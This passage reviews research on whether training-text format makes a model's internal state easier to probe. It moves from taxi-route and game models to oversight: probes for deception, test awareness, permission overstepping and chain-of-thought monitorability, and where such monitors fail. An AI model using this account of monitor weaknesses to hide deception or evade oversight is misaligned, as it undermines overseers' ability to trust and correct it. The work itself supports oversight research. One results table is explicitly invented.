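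While the model wrote, the researchers probed its activations for the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. To check how much of the accuracy came from the probe itself, they changed the meaning of the commands, recomputed the robot's path and fitted new probes to the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. The table gives the average accuracy over the three facts, in percent.

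| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right turns exchanged | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings are always the easiest to read, which is good evidence that the model represents something about the robot's actual state. But the differences are modest. The larger network scores only 6.2 points higher with the original meanings than with all commands reassigned, so most of its high score is weak evidence about what the model represents. The control is also strict, because exchanging left and right produces a mirror image of the path, which a probe can partly derive from a representation of the true path.

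The robot's state is harder to read than the board state in Othello-GPT, where linear probes were nearly perfect. Jin and Rinard averaged the activations over all layers, which may have obscured the state. Their model was also given the final grid and had to find commands that produce it, which is a different task from following commands already written.

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave code models pairs of short Python programs that differ only in how they are written. Both programs in a pair compute the same single digit from the same inputs, but one uses a loop and the other spells out each step. For every layer, they tested whether a linear probe could decode the answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. They also moved these activations into a second run that contained the question but not the program, and tested whether the remaining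 layers could produce the answer.

Averaged over six kinds of task, the probe could read the answer in a seven-billion-parameter model 10.7 layers before the model could produce it without access to the program. The probe may hit the right digit by luck in an early layer, but the main findings held when the researchers required it to be right in two or three layers in a row. The model may still have been computing during the delay, since in a normal run the later layers can look back at the program.

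A linear probe could read the answer at about the same depth in the looped and spelled-out versions. The versions diverged afterwards, when the answer had to be turned into a form that the model's own layers could use. An overseer relying on the probe alone would have seen little difference between the formats, although the format affected what the model could do with the answer.

### Two mechanisms from the same text

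Factors other than format also affect what a probe can decode. In experiments on shuffled objects, Li and colleagues found that transformers trained on identical text each learned one of two mechanisms.

The first combines neighbouring actions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, using the fact that

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l actions, so seven layers are enough for 128 actions. The second mechanism first computes the arrangement's parity, which is whether reaching it takes an odd or even number of swaps, and then finds the rest in a similar way. The researchers found no sign that any model replays the actions one at a time.

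The researchers identified the mechanisms by changing the first action in a sequence and then restoring the original activations in one layer, up to a given position. In models with the first mechanism, the stretch they had to restore doubled with each layer, as expected from the pairing scheme. Linear probes supported the same conclusion. They could read the parity from early layers onward in models with the second mechanism, but only at the last layer or not at all in models with the first, even though they could read the arrangement itself.

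Finding parity is the same problem as working out whether a lamp is on from a log of switch flips, so a linear probe can't get it from the list of actions unless the model has already computed it. A probe for parity would work on one trained model and fail on another that had seen the same text, and sometimes the two models differed only in the order of their training examples. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, while Pythia models usually learned the first when they started from pretrained weights and the second when trained from scratch.

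The researchers could also influence which mechanism a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the second mechanism, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the first. This short stage of training therefore made the parity readable in early layers. However, models with the first mechanism generally performed better on sequences longer than those in training.

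### The geometry of code and prose models

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of representations after training on code and on prose. Its 25 models share a 12-layer architecture and a tokenizer. Each group of five learned from a different kind of text: simple English stories, Python, functions in C, the same functions in assembly language, or the same functions in machine code written as text. Parra gave all the models English sentences and compared their activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two models arrange the sentences in the same way up to rotation and scale.

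| Training text | Similarity between models trained on it |
|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 |

In the later layers, similarity was about 0.39 lower between a story model and a code model than between two story models. So training on prose and training on code lead to different arrangements of the same sentences. The variation in activations was spread over about 26 dimensions in the story models, compared with two or three in the machine-code models. Parra was mainly interested in how well these arrangements match brain activity in people who read or hear the same text. The story models did better on two of four benchmarks for this.

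Comparing the C and assembly models comes closest to isolating the effect of format, because both were trained on the same functions. Their similarity was 0.62, the highest between any two kinds of code and not far below the 0.69 between two assembly models. The similarity between the Python and C models was 0.50, even though Python looks more like C than assembly does, and their training data came from unrelated programs. This suggests that content matters at least as much as notation, although the models also differed in how much of their data was used, since training covered the Python files 6.8 times but only about a third of the assembly.

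These results don't show which models track state better. The sentences were in English, unlike almost anything in the code models' training data, and the machine-code models may have used few dimensions only because they represent most English sentences similarly. Parra also did not probe for any fact about a changing situation. To test this, one could train a separate model on each column of the table of boxes, with the same events in every column, and then probe all three models for the contents of each box after every event. The training sets would need to have the same number of events rather than the same number of tokens, because the session takes more text to describe the same moves.

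## Keeping the notation and changing the training data

A difference between a model trained on PGN and one trained on FEN is hard to interpret unless we know how much two models that share a notation can differ. The best evidence comes from models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. All the routes are written the same way, but the researchers chose them by different methods.

### Taxi routes as text

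*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each street labelled with one of eight compass directions. A route lists the origin and destination, then moves such as N, NW and E, then an end marker. Because the text is a kind of move list that never names the intersections along the way, the taxi's current position is part of the latent state.

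They produced three training sets:

- **Shortest paths** connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi trips (2.9 million routes).
- **Noisy shortest paths** connect such points too, but on 50 versions of the map with randomly lengthened streets, to imitate traffic (31 million routes).
- **Random walks** start at any intersection with equal probability and turn at random for up to 100 steps (91 million routes).

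The transformers trained on these routes did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal moves, and linear probes on the last layer identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model making legal next moves is weak evidence that it has an internal map. They give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model that picks a column at random, without tracking the game, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

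Their compression test therefore evaluates whole continuations. It takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, samples continuations from the model after one route, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model trained on random walks passed in half of the cases, and the other two models passed in 10% or less.

The researchers also drew a map from 6,400 routes generated by each model, adding a false street only when a route was impossible on the real map. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When the researchers put random errors into real routes as often as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

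### Looking for the map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the same random-walk model's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall mean. They then inferred the taxi's position on new routes by finding the closest average. At layer 18 of 48, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

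The model also uses these vectors. In one intervention, the taxi was one move from its destination. The researchers replaced the vector for its position with the vector for another intersection, from which a different move would reach the destination. The model then chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of cases. It chose that move in 8% of cases when they used vectors for random intersections, and in none without an edit.

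A map must also record where each street leads. The researchers trained one linear probe for each compass direction to predict the vector of the intersection reached by moving in that direction. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections not used to fit them.

So why did the model generate impossible routes? It stores 4,516 intersection vectors in a small part of the residual stream, where 244 dimensions account for 90% of their variance. The vectors therefore overlap, with an average angle of 48° between each one and its nearest neighbour, which is a cosine *c* of about 0.67. If the model represents the true intersection with strength *a*, this neighbour registers at strength *ca*, and noise only has to add

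a(1 − c)

for the wrong intersection to come out ahead. At a strength of 360, the median when the model briefly lost its position and recovered, the margin is about 120. At 171, the median in the worst failures, it is only 57. Typical noise in the recovered cases was 56, so a weak position signal leaves little protection.

The signal was weakest in situations the model had rarely seen. Taxis in the training data that had made at least 60 moves were almost never still 20 or more moves from their destination. Such states made up 0.1% of ordinary routes and 5.4% of map-test routes, but accounted for 57% of the routes that left the real map.

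Beckmann and colleagues also explain the failures on the compression test. Both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test was therefore mostly measuring how hard the rest of the trip was.

As a final check, they added the correct intersection's vector after every move. The share of routes that stayed on the map rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Interference therefore explains much of the trouble, but other causes may also contribute, since the compression score only reached 0.69.

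The original behavioural results still stand. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map by the routes a model accepts, and the random-walk model doesn't meet that definition. However, its failures don't show that it lacks an accurate internal map. An overseer who judged the model only by the map drawn from its outputs would have underestimated what it represents.

### The effect of the routes

The defence of the internal map applies only to the model trained on random walks:

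| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 12 × 768 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 1,600 |
| Tokens in the training set | 0.12 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Tokens processed, counting repeats | Not reported | 8.4 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
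| Valid routes when 10% of moves are random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The shortest-paths model has a different architecture, so the cleaner comparison is between the other two, which share an architecture, notation and objective. The noisy-paths model processed more tokens in total, yet 17.1% of intersections were readable in it, compared with 99.6% in the other model.

Differences in what the models must predict probably explain part of this gap. On a shortest path, only one or two moves are plausible, and knowing the rough direction of the destination often helps to choose between them. On a random walk, almost any legal move may come next, so the model has to know every exit from the current intersection. All three models learned the direction of the destination. When the researchers steered the models by this direction, the median error was 23° to 26° for the two trained on shortest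 paths and 18° for the one trained on random walks.

The training sets also differ in coverage. Random walks start at every intersection equally often and include detours, while the other routes start where real passengers did and seldom head away from the destination. The random-walk set also contains three times as many routes as the noisy one. To separate these causes, researchers could train a model on as many shortest paths as there are random walks, with the endpoints chosen uniformly from all intersections.

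The low percentages depend partly on how the researchers read the activations. In a separate test on the shortest-paths model, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection with 92.3% accuracy, against 53.9% for the averaged vectors, so the activations largely contain the position. But the probe's directions worked less well than the averages for moving the taxi (20.5% success against 35.5%). The probe's high accuracy therefore overstates how much of this information the researchers could show that the model uses.

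Training data has similar effects in board games. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 on the compression test when trained on random games and 0.00 when trained on championship games. For chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trained models with one architecture on UCI games for three epochs each, then had an opponent choose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. Here, however, the opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games and in about 39% against one trained on 16 million human games.

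The human-game model's advantage shrank when play began from unfamiliar positions. After 60 random opening moves, the opponent succeeded 86% of the time. Because it was trained on human games, the model played familiar moves, which kept it in positions like those in its training data. A test that starts from each model's own training data can therefore favour the model trained on the narrower data.

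### Training a model to predict its next internal state

Researchers can also change the training objective while keeping the text the same. Next-token training doesn't require a model to gather the whole situation in one vector, as Code Llama's handling of the boxes showed. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model can predict the next token perfectly even if its final vector leaves out information that matters later. The same holds for models trained to predict several tokens at once.

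Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second task to address this. Let h_t be the model's final-layer vector after token t. A small extra network receives h_t and the next token, and has to predict the model's own next vector:

ĥ_(t+1) = g(h_t, x_(t+1)).

The training loss combines the usual next-token loss with penalties for the difference between ĥ_(t+1) and h_(t+1), and between the token predictions that the two vectors produce. If the next-token and next-vector predictions are both perfect, h_t must contain everything relevant to the future, because h_t predicts the next token, h_t and that token give the next vector, and these two steps can repeat to the end of the text. For a taxi, this requires h_t to contain information about where each possible move leads. The extra network is needed only during training.

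Teoh and colleagues trained several models on the random walks, all with 48 layers and a width of 384. Next-latent prediction reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final vectors from 160 under ordinary training to 53, and raised the share of valid routes under frequent detours from 85% to 95%. But a model trained to predict the next eight tokens also reached 95%, with 58 effective dimensions, so these gains don't depend on predicting internal states.

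The effect on streets may be more specific. Beckmann and colleagues compared the next-latent model with the ordinary model of the same size. Probes for the next intersection improved from 81.9% to 94.8%, while the current intersection was already readable almost every time in both models (99.7% and 99.9%). This fits the added task, which directly rewards the model for preparing the information that the street probe tests for.

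Another test of the same knowledge favored the ordinary model. The researchers inserted an intersection's vector, supplied a move and measured which intersections' vectors grew most. The correct next intersection was among the top five in 39.7% of cases for the ordinary model and 17.5% for the next-latent model. They suspect that the test is too artificial, because it supplies only one past position and the models normally use many. That is plausible, since the score also fell during ordinary training while the street probes improved. The evidence that next-latent prediction makes streets easier to read from the model is stronger than the evidence that it makes the model use them more.

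### Why places with the same exits look alike

Suppose two intersections both allow only N and E. If we ignore the destination, the model should make the same two moves more likely at both. The score for a move m is u_m · h, the dot product of the move's output weights and the final vector, so the final vectors at the two intersections must give similar scores for every move. An easy way to achieve this is for the vectors themselves to be similar.

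The intersections fall into 104 groups by their permitted moves. In the large random-walk model, 91% of intersection vectors were closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model through training and found that the groups formed early. After 1,500 updates, 87% of its vectors were closest to their own group's average, but only 9% of intersections could be read with at least 90% accuracy. After 300,000 updates, these figures were 89% and 99.6%.

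This grouping makes mistakes less harmful, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still choose a legal move. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) takes a more critical view. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on small datasets in which each Othello board had an arbitrary label. The models tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board itself, its incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards.

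The two findings are compatible. Vectors 48° apart are easy to separate with enough labelled examples of each intersection, but a classifier fitted on a few examples may treat the whole group as one place. A classifier is therefore likely to need more labels to detect a fact that doesn't affect the next move, even if the model represents it.

It may also be necessary to look in several layers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on text that repeats a pattern of two random bits and a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first still affects the third. The final layer lost some distinctions like this, which matter only for later tokens. When the researchers read all layers together, distances between the model's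 representations closely matched distances between the true states (R² = 0.95), and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (0.31).

The format influences which states belong together because it determines which tokens can follow each state. If the taxi data named the next intersection instead of a compass direction, very few intersections would permit exactly the same next tokens, and most of the pressure to group them should disappear. No one appears to have trained a model on this version of the data.

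### What a format experiment must hold fixed

The taxi results show why any comparison of formats, including the missing chess experiment, must hold four things fixed.

**Coverage of situations.** Length limits can leave two training sets with different games even if both start from the same ones. Vafa and colleagues dropped routes of more than 100 tokens, and a similar limit in chess would remove more games from the training set with the longer notation. Tests should also include unfamiliar situations. In *Chess-World-Model*, every move token in the random test games also occurs in the human training games, so unknown tokens can't explain the models' lower accuracy on random games.

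The next-latent prediction objective changed street readability by 13 percentage points with the text unchanged. If two formats also differed in their training targets, a gap of this size between them could come from the targets alone.

**Architecture.** Position was easiest to read at layer 18 in the wide random-walk model and at layer 40 in the narrow one. If the models being compared also differed in architecture, a shift like this could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

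**Training budget.** In the small model that Beckmann and colleagues followed, probes could read 9% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy after 1,500 updates, 71% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. A difference between two formats at a single early checkpoint could therefore reflect only how fast the models learn. As with code and prose, researchers should train the models on the same number of events rather than tokens, and compare them at several checkpoints until the probe scores stop changing.

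## Data format as a tool for oversight

Overseers of an AI agent would like to read facts such as those in the table below, and developers might be able to design training text that makes those facts easier to read.

| Fact | Why an overseer wants to know it | Where correct labels could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Which permissions the agent currently has | An agent may overstep them by mistake or knowingly | The system's access records |
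| Whether the model takes its situation for a test | Good behaviour in a recognized test says little about behaviour elsewhere | Developers know which prompts are tests, but not what the model makes of them |
| Whether the model believes its own answer | A false answer may be an error or a deception | Correctness is only a stand-in for belief |
| What the model plans to do | The overseer could step in before it acts | Its later actions, unless the plan changes |

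Permissions are the closest analogue to chess, because a program can replay a log of grants and withdrawals, like a move list, to find the current access rights.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained models on text designed for this purpose and measured whether such facts became easier to read. The argument for the proposal is based on inferences from board games and arithmetic, and on studies of probes and written reasoning.

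### Three ways to put the state into the text

Suppose an agent belongs to a group called editors, which may write to a folder called reports. An administrator removes the agent from the group, and the agent then tries to save a file.

| Design | Training text |
|---|---|
| Plain log | `editors: write reports`, `remove agent from editors`, `agent: save draft.txt` |
| Occasional annotation | The same log, with a tag such as `no-write` before about 15% of the agent's actions |
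| Regular report | The same log, with a line such as `STATE: write none` after every event |
| Large output unit | The same log, with one token before every action that stands for the agent's access to all folders at once |

Occasional annotations are tags added at random points in the log, like the randomly annotated piece types in chess. A program computes each tag from the log. Because the model can't predict where a tag will appear, it has to give the tags some probability before every action, and it lowers its loss by favouring the correct one. The overseer leaves the tags out when the agent is at work, but can still check the probabilities the model gives them. If the model gives `no-write` a probability of 0.12 and `may-write` 0.03, its estimated probability that it lacks write access is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.03), or 80%.

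For facts with many possible values, the overseer could add an opening word such as `access:` to a copy of the session and see how the model continues. Adding it to the agent's own log might change what the agent does next. However, the model can work out the answer only after it sees the opening word, as Code Llama did with the boxes, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had worked out the fact beforehand.

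A model first predicts each regular report, which then becomes part of its input, like the printed variables in an execution trace. An outside auditor could read these reports without access to the model's activations.

When a single output token encodes several facts, the model must compute them all by one known position. For example, a token that lists whether each of eight folders is open or closed needs a vocabulary of 2⁸ = 256 tokens. With eight yes-or-no tokens instead, the model could compute the state of one folder at a time. Under the minimal computation hypothesis, all eight facts should be readable from the model's internal state just before the single token, though this is an inference from results on three-digit sums. The design also doesn't scale, since 20 folders would need a vocabulary of over a million tokens.

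Reasoning models complicate this design. Baeumel and colleagues point out that a model that can write intermediate results first has less to work out in a single pass. An agent could list its folders one by one in its reasoning and then copy the list into the large token. The overseer could still read the facts at that position, but would not learn whether the agent had represented them earlier.

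### What probes can read in existing models

Detecting whether a model's sum is correct is a simple problem related to detecting whether the model believes its own answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and probed its activations at the equals sign. They looked at the hundreds digit, which this model writes first, and chose the sums so that the model got about half of them wrong. In the last layers, probes identified the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Other probes identified the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the model often wrote a different one. Most detectors that predicted whether the model's digit was right were also over 90% accurate.

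A probe could get the correct digit by adding the numbers itself. To check this, the researchers trained small networks on layer 5. These networks recovered the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could find the sum only in later layers, so the model probably does some of the addition. The error detectors lack a proper baseline. Sun and colleagues compared them with guessing, but a classifier that sees only the two numbers might do better than guessing by learning which sums the model tends to get wrong.

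Detectors trained only on bare sums were also about 85% accurate on addition steps in word problems. One detector flagged 200 of 685 such steps, and 178 of those flagged were wrong. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps fixed at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%), and most versions of the request left every correct step unchanged.

Detectors like these would raise many more false alarms on a model that rarely makes mistakes. If a model gets 100 of 10,000 sums wrong and a detector is 90% accurate on both right and wrong sums, the detector flags 90 errors and 990 correct sums, so only one alarm in twelve is real.

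Štefánik and colleagues found something similar for harder arithmetic. When a model got a multiplication wrong, a probe on at least one layer recovered the right result in 26% of cases, although searching many layers gives the probe more chances to be right by luck. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for the correct result repaired up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. This is good evidence that models use these patterns, but the researchers had to supply the correct answer, so an overseer couldn't use the method on a problem nobody has solved.

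For facts other than numbers, the text alone may reveal the answer. Garg compared published probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees only the short sequences of characters and words in the input. On true and false statements that compare two numbers, this classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there is weak evidence of what the model represents. In a harder test, of transfer, Garg trained on the number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations. The text classifier fell to chance (0.49), while the probes reached 0.97. The models evidently represent something about truth that the wording does not reveal.

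Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status did worse by this standard. Their accuracy in Llama 2 chat models was 0.94 to 0.98, and the text classifier's was 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them. Probing a model on text that contains tags or reports has the same problem, because the probe may detect only the words.

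A probe for truth doesn't necessarily show what a model believes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes in a game about a single secret bit. It claims only that a linear probe can recover the bit where the model answers, and explicitly does not claim that the model still holds the bit as a working belief.

### Deception and test awareness

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even 2% is a lot for a long task. If false alarms were independent, a harmless run of 50 turns would trigger at least one with a probability of

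1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The probe also didn't read the agents' own activations. The agents were Gemini models, and the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their transcripts. The result therefore shows what a second model can detect from the transcript, which a good text classifier might detect too. *Caught in the Act* (2025) includes a comparison with a text classifier, GPT-4o.

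Format is a particular problem for probes of test awareness. Most tests look like benchmark questions and most ordinary requests look like chat, so a probe can separate the two by layout. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, which are too weak a baseline. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, matched prompt lengths and then rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions. A standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests.

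Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, and the error fell to 7.2%, but this may not have solved the problem. All the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and all the casually worded tests from one dialogue dataset, so the new probe could have learned to recognize the sources. It classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

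The wording used to build a probe matters as well. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrapped identical tasks in 36 pairs of prompts, one announcing a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, changing only the wording of the ordinary-use prompt moved the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Two directions built from the same wording on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different wordings averaged 0.37. A fixed tag in the training text would give the model a standard wording for the fact. But the resulting direction might be specific to the tag, so researchers would have to test it on situations described in many other ways.

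### Written reasoning as a state report

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the best-studied case in which overseers read a model's state from its output, although nobody designed the reasoning text as a state report. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls such monitoring a fragile opportunity because certain kinds of training might make the reasoning less informative, and models that reason in continuous vectors produce no readable reasoning.

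*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate written reasoning on whether a person can follow it and on whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored high. These ratings describe ordinary behaviour and don't show how a model would write if it were trying to evade a monitor.

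Training can improve such text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning z makes its own output o easier to predict. For each prompt x they sample n pairs of reasoning and output, and pair i earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k))],

where |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose n is 4 and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would carry no information about it and earn nothing. A penalty on changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning makes it costly for the model to invent a private code.

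They applied this to a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested how well a text monitor and a linear probe could predict, partway through the reasoning, whether the response would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Benchmark | Text monitor (Qwen3.5) | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
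| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

This result comes closest to showing that changing what a model writes can also make its activations easier to read. However, the probe's lead over the text monitor did not grow on any of the benchmarks. The activations may be easier to read only because they reflect the clearer text the model has just written. On two of the benchmarks, the model also gave fewer unsafe responses after training, so the probe was tested on different examples.

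### Does writing the state down empty the activations?

Once a report is in the text, the model can retrieve the fact from there when processing later tokens, so it has less need to store the fact elsewhere. This objection applies most to regular reports. Annotations largely avoid it because they are rare in training and absent at test time. Developers could also block later tokens from attending to the reports.

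*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) provides the nearest test. The researchers trained versions of a small Llama model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after reasoning in continuous vectors. They ran each question with and without a hint, a remark in which the user suggests an answer, and counted the model as relying on the hint if it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. They then tested whether a probe on the answer tokens could detect this reliance using only the run with the hint.

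On mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was about 0.91 for both the direct and the written-reasoning models, so even when models wrote out their reasoning, their activations still held the information the probe detects. On common-sense questions, it was about 0.94 for the direct models and 0.81 for the written-reasoning models. That gap fits the objection, though the models also differed in other ways. The written-reasoning models learned to write equations or supporting facts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model writes down the fact the overseer wants to read.

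### Can a report come apart from the state the model uses?

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) induced a "pain" state in a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could detect it where the answer forms. Yet when asked about the state in various ways, the model hardly ever reported it more often than in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points. The same model learned to name the state without error when trained to do so, which is encouraging for designs that use annotations.

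*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap between internal and written signs of test awareness. In six open models, probes separated tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the written outputs, and the probe's score on a prompt hardly predicted the judge's (the rank correlation stayed below 0.19). Part of this gap may come from poor probes, since the tests also differed from the ordinary requests in layout. But adding the probe direction to the activations made the four steered models mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection to what they write.

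A useful self-report from a model must be accurate and must change when the underlying state changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the second property grounding. A model's description of itself as a transformer is accurate, but the model may only be repeating its training text.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau show how to test for grounding. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters, each with hidden numerical preferences about five attributes. They never trained it to describe those preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its choices already followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions barely matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

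They then built 32 pairs of models on these two checkpoints and measured which weights contributed to choosing and which to describing. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate descriptions draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, one group started from a checkpoint with three times as much training as the other's, which could also have made the patterns more alike.

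Another experiment suggests a way to make a model's reports match its decisions. A 14-billion-parameter model described its preferences poorly when the researchers trained all 40 layers, and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The layers that put things into words can apparently use preferences stored early in the network. Developers who train on state reports could also try training only the early layers.

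### Good-looking reports, missing labels and lost capability

A model trained to write reports may learn to please its readers instead of reporting accurately. This risk is greatest when a monitor's approval is part of the reward, because the model can then increase its reward by changing the report instead of its behaviour. A simple remedy for reports about permissions is to score them only against the access records. Anwar and colleagues likewise use no monitor in training, so the model gets no direct signal about what a monitor would miss. They accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to control what it reveals. Not punishing an agent for what it reports would also help, since such punishment would encourage false reports even when the original labels were correct.

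For most safety-relevant facts, no program can supply the labels. Fitting a reliable truth probe in the secret-bit game required labelled examples of deception, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that an overseer may have none for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. Researchers can sometimes create the ground truth. Atkinson and colleagues planted the preferences, so they knew what an honest report should contain. Ferreira and colleagues got their labels by running each question twice. Running questions twice could also label other influences on a model's decisions, but it can't show whether a model internally represents its situation as a test.

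How much a format reduces capability depends on its design. Whole-number tokens lowered accuracy on sums, while the random piece letters in chess barely reduced performance. Both results come from small models on narrow tasks, so they may not apply to agents.

The most capable large reasoning models are not the easiest to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) ranks 12 models by how much their reasoning helps a weaker model. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th, while QwQ, at 51%, ranked near the top. These models differ in many ways, so the ranking doesn't show that legibility lowers accuracy. Anwar and colleagues changed legibility within one model, GPT-OSS-120B. They first trained it to write shorter reasoning, which made it harder to monitor, and then applied their reward. On one science benchmark, this recovered 56% of the lost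 monitorability and undid about 20% of the reduction in length. On two other benchmarks, accuracy held steady or improved, and the main drawback was longer text.

### A decisive experiment

Permissions are the best place to start because a program can label every case. Researchers could generate 200,000 office sessions with eight folders, in which access depends on group membership, expiry dates and revocations. They would write each session both as a plain log and as a log with a correct access tag before 15% of the agent's actions. A control set would have the same number of tags, but about something irrelevant, such as whether the folder's name has an even number of letters. They would train five models from scratch on each set, with the same architecture and number of events.

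All tests would use plain logs. At the token just before each action, a linear probe would predict whether the agent may write to a given folder. The floor would be the score of a classifier that uses the last event to mention the folder and the number of grants and withdrawals so far, but doesn't combine them with group membership or expiry dates. The ceiling is 1 because the log determines access. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

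| Measure | Plain logs | Logs with access tags |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, familiar sessions (floor 0.80) | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Share of the gap between floor and ceiling | 30% | 75% |
| Probe accuracy, changed conditions (floor 0.70) | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Share of the gap between floor and ceiling | 27% | 60% |
| Edits to the access direction that change the action as intended | 40% | 70% |
| Same-sized edits in random directions that do so | 3% | 3% |
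| Tasks completed | 91% | 90% |

Each share comes from Garg's formula. By this measure, the tagged model's probe recovers two and a half times as much of what the simple classifier misses, even though the raw scores of 0.86 and 0.95 are fairly close. If the models with irrelevant tags also reached 75%, the gain would come from the extra tokens and not from their content.

The intervention edits the activations so that the probe classifies a closed folder as open, or the reverse, and researchers check whether the agent's next action changes to match. They should also record the model's predictions for the tags. If an edit flipped the predicted tag in 90% of cases but the action in only 5%, the model would have learned to fill in tags from a copy of the fact that has little effect on its decisions. A high probe score would then make the probe seem more useful for oversight than it is.

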